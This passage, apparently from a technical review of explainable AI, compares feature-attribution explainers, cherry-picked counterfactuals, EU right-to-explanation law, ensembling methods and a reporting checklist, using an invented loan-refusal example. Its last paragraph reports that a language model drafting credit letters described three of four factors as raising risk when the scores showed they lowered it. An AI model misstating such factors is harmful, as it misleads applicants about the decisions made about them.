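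The more explainers a bank can choose from, the more likely it is to find an explanation that suits it. Suppose its model relies on race, and each of six explainers has an 80% chance of listing race among the main reasons for a refusal. If the six were independent, the chance that at least one left race out would be $1 - 0.8^6$, or 74%. Real explainers are related, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

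Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can do little about this. The examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an examiner with enough access to do more should test the decisions directly instead. They conclude that explanations produced after training are unsuitable for adversarial situations, and that a society unwilling to leave the provider any discretion should insist on models that people can interpret directly. This conclusion is persuasive where the provider chooses everything but weaker where a regulator fixes the explainer and the baseline in advance, though even then the provider could build a model that deceives the prescribed explainer.

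Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study selective reporting of counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion.

In one of their examples, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Of five possible explanations, the one with the fewest changes is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at all five before announcing that it will use the one with the smallest overall distance instead. That explanation is that she needed to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older. The two distances are almost equal, at 1.025 for this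 explanation and 1.044 for the one that mentions gender, and both criteria are in common use.

Hinns and colleagues found that auditors would have great difficulty detecting cherry-picking, even with full access to the explanation procedure. Cherry-picking often changed the quality of explanations less than quality already varied among honest ones. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. Their experiments don't cover feature attributions, but a provider could cherry-pick those too by choosing the explainer or the baseline after seeing the results.

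### What EU law requires

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions but doesn't prescribe an explainer. The leading case is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit standing was very good.

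The Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible and let her understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the actual rating.

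The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA interpreted this broadly. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't specify an explainer either.

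It is unclear whether a chart of SHAP values would satisfy the Court. Such a chart can show which data affected the prediction relative to a baseline, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that it can't reliably show how the prediction would have changed if the data had been slightly different. A lender that wants to give the kind of explanation the Court suggested would do better to change the applicant's data and run the model again.

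This still leaves the lender some choice, because many different changes could have reversed the decision and the judgment doesn't specify which ones to report. The judgment does provide some protection against a lender reporting only the changes that suit it. A company that withholds information because it contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could compare the explanation with how the system actually works, which the customer can't do alone.

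## Using and reporting more than one explainer

A lender that has run several explainers on the same refusal can merge the results into a single ranking, change the model so that the explainers agree, or report the results side by side.

### Averaging and voting

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, merge rankings with a weighted average. They give more weight to explainers that agree with the rest, and count two explainers as agreeing if cases with similar explanations under one also have similar explanations under the other. If $r_{e,i}$ is the rank that explainer $e$ gives feature $i$, and $a_e$ is the explainer's average agreement with the others, the merged rank is

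$$\bar r_i = \frac{\sum_e a_e\, r_{e,i}}{\sum_e a_e}$$

This is presumably the intended formula. In the published version, the weights cancel out and leave the plain average, but the method's results differ from those of the plain average, so the software must use a different formula.

The test covered five explainers (LIME, KernelSHAP, Deep-SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MAPLE) and eight datasets, with one neural network per dataset. Pirie and colleagues used the merged rankings as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a case's outcome from the five most similar cases. Good weights should help the model find cases that are similar in the ways that matter.

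On a dataset of 345 people with and without liver disorders, this model's accuracy was 64% with no weights, 77% with the plain average of the local rankings and 84% with AGREE. Across the eight datasets, AGREE matched or beat the plain average on seven. The best single explainer tied with AGREE on three datasets (including the liver data, where MAPLE alone also reached 84%) and beat it on the other five. But the best explainer differed between datasets, and an analyst wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. With global rankings, the liver result reversed, with 84% for the plain average and 77% for AGREE.

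Like ROAR, this test can reward a ranking for features that are informative in the data but that the network doesn't use.

Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (2025) weights explainers by robustness instead of agreement, giving more weight to those whose scores change smoothly as the input changes. The weighted average and the plain mean both did better on infidelity than the median or the most robust single explanation. When the explainers are equally robust, their weights are equal and the two averages are identical, so the choice between them is trivial, as Pirie notes.

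Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), compared four voting rules with simple averaging as ways to combine explainers. In the best-known rule, the Borda count, each explainer gives an image patch points according to its rank, and the patch with the most points ranks first. They used ten explainers, two networks and four image datasets, and measured the network's accuracy after hiding the 20 top-ranked patches. Lower accuracy means the hidden patches mattered more to the network's predictions.

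| Method | ImageNet | DermaMNIST (skin images) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explainer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Four voting rules, all ten explainers | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Four voting rules, filtered explainers | 0.30–0.32 | 0.48–0.49 |

These results are for ResNet-18, one of the networks. Voting over all ten explainers was usually no better than using the best one. Voting helped once Xu and colleagues kept only a top group of explanations whose distances from the merged ranking followed the pattern that the voting rules assume. They credit this match for the improvement, but dropping weak explainers might have been enough. A simple average of the same filtered group would have tested this, but they report a simple average only for all ten explainers. On ImageNet, the filtered votes did worse than the best single explainer on a second measure, based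 on how often hiding the patches changes the predicted class.

Including a poor model can also make a vote among explanations less accurate. *WISCA* (2025) merged explanations from several models and checked whether the expected variables ranked highest. Voting did badly on three datasets, and a nearest-neighbour model included in the vote had performed poorly in training on all three.

Averaging scores instead of ranks requires putting them on a common scale. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* rescales SHAP and LIME scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them. Home ownership, LIME's top feature, scores 1 with LIME and so averages at least 0.5, even though SHAP ranks it eleventh. It would rank above a feature that scored 0.45 with both explainers.

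### Why a consensus can be wrong

The linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$, for which three explainers each put a different feature first, shows how much a vote depends on who takes part. The table gives each feature's average rank:

| Panel | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Gradient×Input, Shapley values | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 | $x_3$ |
| The same three, plus SmoothGrad and the average gradient along a path | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.80 | $x_1$ |
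| The same three, plus Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, all with a baseline of zero | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.83 | $x_2$ |

The two explainers added in the second row measure slopes, so they repeat the gradient's ranking. The three added in the third row repeat the ranking of Gradient×Input. Any of the three features can rank first depending on which explainers are included, even though every explainer measures its own quantity exactly. Weighting explainers by agreement, as AGREE does, would make this worse, because near-copies of one method agree with each other and gain weight.

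Voting works when all the explainers are estimating the same correct ranking, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. Suppose three explainers each have an 80% chance of identifying which of two features matters more. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single explainer, if they always make the same errors.

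For an average of $n$ scores, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and with a correlation of $r$ between any two errors, the variance of the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big]$$

Averaging five explainers removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 16% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging more explainers could never remove more than 20%.

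Related explainers fail the independence condition because they share baselines and algorithms. Five methods with a baseline of zero will all miss the effect of a clean criminal record, so even their unanimous vote will be wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of one model are never independent, but argue that this matters little in practice. In their experiment, training the models on separate parts of the data made no meaningful difference to the quality of the merged explanations. Separate training data made the models more independent, but the explainers still shared their methods' biases.

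Repeated runs of one explainer meet the conditions for averaging if each run draws fresh random samples. Averaging the scores from ten runs of KernelSHAP is therefore sound, and has much the same effect as one run with ten times as many samples.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the explanations. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), trains a neural network to predict well and to make Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree. The network minimises

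$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\,\rho_{\text{Spearman}} + (1-\mu)\,\rho_{\text{Pearson}}\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.)

They tested six explainers on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. It also rose for pairs that played no part in training. SmoothGrad and LIME went from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. The cost in accuracy was modest (all figures are percentages, with $\mu = 0.75$ for PEAR):

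| Dataset | Ordinary network | PEAR, $\lambda = 0.5$ | PEAR, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| California Housing | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Electricity | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 73.3 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a logistic regression. The network failed to do so on California Housing when using only Pearson's correlation at $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduced its accuracy to 80.3%.

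To check that the explanations were still informative, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature ranked in the top five. On two datasets, this generally happened less often with PEAR. On California Housing, it happened more often for five of the six explainers, with the largest increase for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4% of cases. That is still far below the 98.5% expected from random rankings, but it shows that explainers can agree more with one another while ranking irrelevant features highly more often.

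PEAR also made the networks behave more like linear models. That can't fully explain the higher agreement, because a standard penalty on large weights made the networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement. Linear models also don't guarantee agreement, as the voting example shows.

The method suits a developer who hasn't yet chosen a model and values simpler behaviour. It doesn't help a lender that must explain a loan it has already refused, because the retrained network is a different model and may rely on different factors.

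### Choosing among equally accurate models

In *EXAGREE*, Li, Deng and Barnard (2024) also change the model, but to match a feature ranking that a particular person expects or prefers. They start from a trained model and sample variants whose prediction error is at most a small percentage higher. For each variant, they compute the features' global importance by randomising one feature at a time. They then search for the variant whose ranking correlates best with that person's ranking.

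There may be no variant that matches the preferred ranking. For example, if income's lowest importance across the variants is higher than age's highest, no variant ranks age above income. A later version of *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of up to 0.43 in faithfulness and 0.51 in plausibility (agreement with the preferred ranking) across six datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

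The gains in the first version's tables are often much smaller. On Adult Income, the rank correlation with the preferred ranking rose from 0.82 to 0.93 when the search started from a logistic regression, and stayed at 0.85 when it started from a neural network. No real stakeholders took part in these tests. The coefficients of a logistic regression served as both the preferred ranking and the correct answer for measuring faithfulness, even for explanations of the neural network. A higher faithfulness score for the network therefore means only that its explanation was closer to the logistic regression's coefficients.

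Choosing a model this way can be legitimate. If two models predict equally well and one relies less on age, a hospital or lender may have good reason to prefer it, and the explanation can accurately show the difference. The danger is that people will choose a model because its explanation confirms what they already believe. A lender could also ask for a model whose explanation ranks gender last and get one that relies on a close substitute for gender.

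### Showing the conflicts to an analyst

*XALIGN*, a 2026 visual tool that works with random forests, keeps conflicts between explanations visible. Unlike Visagreement, which compares only feature attributions, it also extracts if-then rules from the model. For each range of a feature's values, it shows the average score from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, along with a square sized by the number of rules that use that range.

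On German Credit, all three explainers and the rules linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the explainers agreed with one another, but the rules showed the opposite association. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME gave positive scores to the youngest applicants and negative scores to several older groups, while KernelSHAP gave scores close to zero to everyone but the youngest.

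The tool's developers would treat such conflicts as a reason for caution, but some have simple causes that an analyst can check. For example, a difference between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP suggests different baselines, different value functions or too few samples. The number of rules can also be misleading because, as the developers point out, a split deep in a tree adds to the count even if it affects hardly anyone.

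Three specialists, two in visualisation and one in meteorology, tried XALIGN. All agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. One agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explainers than the others, found the link between rules and scores harder to follow. A lender could reasonably give such a tool to its analysts, but an applicant would need something simpler.

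### Using a model that can be read directly

With a readable model, nobody has to guess whether an explainer has described it correctly. How much accuracy is lost depends on the kind of readable model. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a logistic regression was 3.3 to 8.0 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary neural network, but in the heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, an explainable boosting machine nearly matched the best of ten models. Anyone considering a complex model for decisions about people should first try a flexible readable one, such as an explainable boosting machine.

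Even with a readable model, whoever explains it must choose between reporting its coefficients and reporting differences from the average. Li, Deng and Barnard also warn in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* that explaining a single model can mislead when many near-optimal models give different attributions. But outsiders with access to a readable model can recompute every contribution, which matters most when the organisation that made the decision also chooses the explanation.

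### A procedure for comparing and reporting

When a complex model is already in use, the most defensible course is to compare a few suitable explainers and report where they conflict. The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 covers much of what such a report needs. Its items, R1 to R10, fit into the following steps:

1. **State the question** before running any explainer, including who is asking and what they want to compare. The checklist has no separate item for this.
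2. **Fix the output, features and baseline.** Name the model and the exact number it outputs (R1), say what counts as one feature and whether the scores keep their signs (R2), and describe the baseline rows (R3).
3. **Pick explainers that answer the question.** Give the value function or the way the method perturbs inputs (R4), the path or sampling scheme (R5), and the properties that the scores satisfy, such as adding up to the prediction (R6). List every explainer tried, including any left out of the results. The checklist doesn't ask for this list, but without it a provider could show only the explanation it likes.
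4. **Check convergence.** Report sample sizes, random seeds and the variation between runs (R7).
5. **Test each explanation.** Check that the scores change when the model's parameters or the training labels are random (R8), and report one measure of faithfulness and one of stability (R9). The faithfulness test should use the baseline that the question calls for.
6. **Score agreement against chance,** then look for the cause of any conflict. Sarpong and Commey advise comparing outputs and features first, then value functions and baselines, then approximation errors. Only if all of these match should the report call the methods substantively different. When interactions are the cause, Herbinger and colleagues' regions or adaptive feature grouping may remove the conflict.
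7. **Report the shared findings and the conflicts,** along with known weaknesses that apply to the case, such as correlated features (R10).

Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist and give a short completed example, which uses TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference rows. The example shows that filling in every item doesn't guarantee a sound report. TreeSHAP's scores are exact only for those 1,000 rows, and another random 1,000 would give somewhat different scores, yet the example reports no sampling error on the grounds that TreeSHAP is exact. It also reports infidelity to Gaussian noise, a test that suits gradients better than Shapley values.

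### The procedure applied to a loan refusal

In this invented example, a bank has refused a woman a loan of €12,000, and she asks why the model rated her as riskier than the people it approves. Answering her requires a comparison with approved applicants, which a plain gradient doesn't provide. The analyst computes Shapley values with TreeSHAP, and also uses occlusion to see how her risk rating changes when a single feature takes the values of approved applicants.

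| Feature | TreeSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Loan amount | +0.40 | +0.55 |
| Income | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Account balance | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Years in job | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Other loans | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Loan duration | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Housing | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The resulting report might read:

> **Explanation of a loan refusal (invented example)**
>
> *Question.* Why did the model rate this applicant as riskier than approved applicants?
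>
> *Model and baseline (R1–R3).* The model is an ensemble of boosted trees with eight features. The signed scores explain the applicant's predicted log-odds of default, which are −0.35 (a 41% risk). The bank refuses applications above 35%. The baseline is a random sample of 500 approved applicants, whose log-odds average −1.80.
>
> *Explainers (R4–R7).* The analyst ran only TreeSHAP and occlusion, both under the marginal rule with the same 500 rows. TreeSHAP's scores add up to the gap of 1.45 between the applicant and the baseline, but occlusion's scores need not. A second sample of 500 rows changed no score by more than 0.02.
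>
> *Tests (R8–R9).* After the analyst retrained the model on shuffled outcomes, the TreeSHAP ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the original. Giving the top three features the values of approved applicants lowered the log-odds by 1.20, against an average of 0.62 for three features picked at random. Changing the applicant's numerical values by 1% left the top three the same.
>
> *Shared findings.* Both explainers have the same top three features: missed payments, loan amount and income. A random ranking would have the same top three in one case out of 56. The explainers share a baseline, so their agreement doesn't show that this baseline is the right one.
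>
> *Conflict.* Missed payments rank first under TreeSHAP but third under occlusion because the two explainers treat an interaction differently. A large loan adds more risk when income is low. TreeSHAP splits this joint effect of 0.30 between loan amount and income, while occlusion counts it in full for both. The bank therefore does not name a single main reason.
>
> *Limits (R10).* Income and years in job are correlated, so the explainers tested some unrealistic combinations. Of ten retrained models, nine had the same top three features, and one had account balance in place of income. The scores do not show what the applicant could change. When the analyst reran the model with a loan of €9,000, the predicted risk fell to 33%, below the cut-off.

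The applicant needs a much shorter letter. It could tell her that the model rated her as riskier than approved applicants mainly because she had missed payments and because the loan was large for her income, and that the model would have approved a loan of €9,000.

A bank that uses a language model to write such letters should check every statement against the signs of the scores. The system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gave a language model the four main factors in a credit decision and the direction of each. In one audited case, the text described three of the four as raising the risk when their scores showed they lowered it.
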